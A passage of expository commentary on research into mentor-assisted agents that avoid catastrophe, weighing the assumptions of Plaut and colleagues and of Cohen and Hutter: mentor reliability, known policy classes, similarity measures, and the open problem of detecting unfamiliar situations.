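Every guarantee that relies on a mentor is relative to that mentor's performance. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that it may be better not to build an application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

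Cohen and Hutter have the mentor act in the agent's place rather than approve its plans, because a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions proposed by a machine, even one that person would never take by accident. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work also shows the agent what to do. Acting is easier than supervising, but this approach assumes that the mentor can take over at once, and a person who has not been needed for a month may be slow to respond.

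The assumption of a known policy class is harder to check. The algorithm has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and we do not have such a description of real people's habits. A larger class is more likely to contain the policy, but the bounds on regret and on the number of questions get worse as the dimension of the class grows.

Similarity is the weakest point, because it has to work where danger is new. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would treat a dangerous case as familiar. They reply that a better measure would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to compute distances to earlier cases, not to understand the measure.

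But to build that measure, somebody has to know about the jump, or the agent has to learn about it from data that include both sides. The same applies to the edge of the stairwell. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one remains a major open problem. Designers can't drop the assumption of local generalisation, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.
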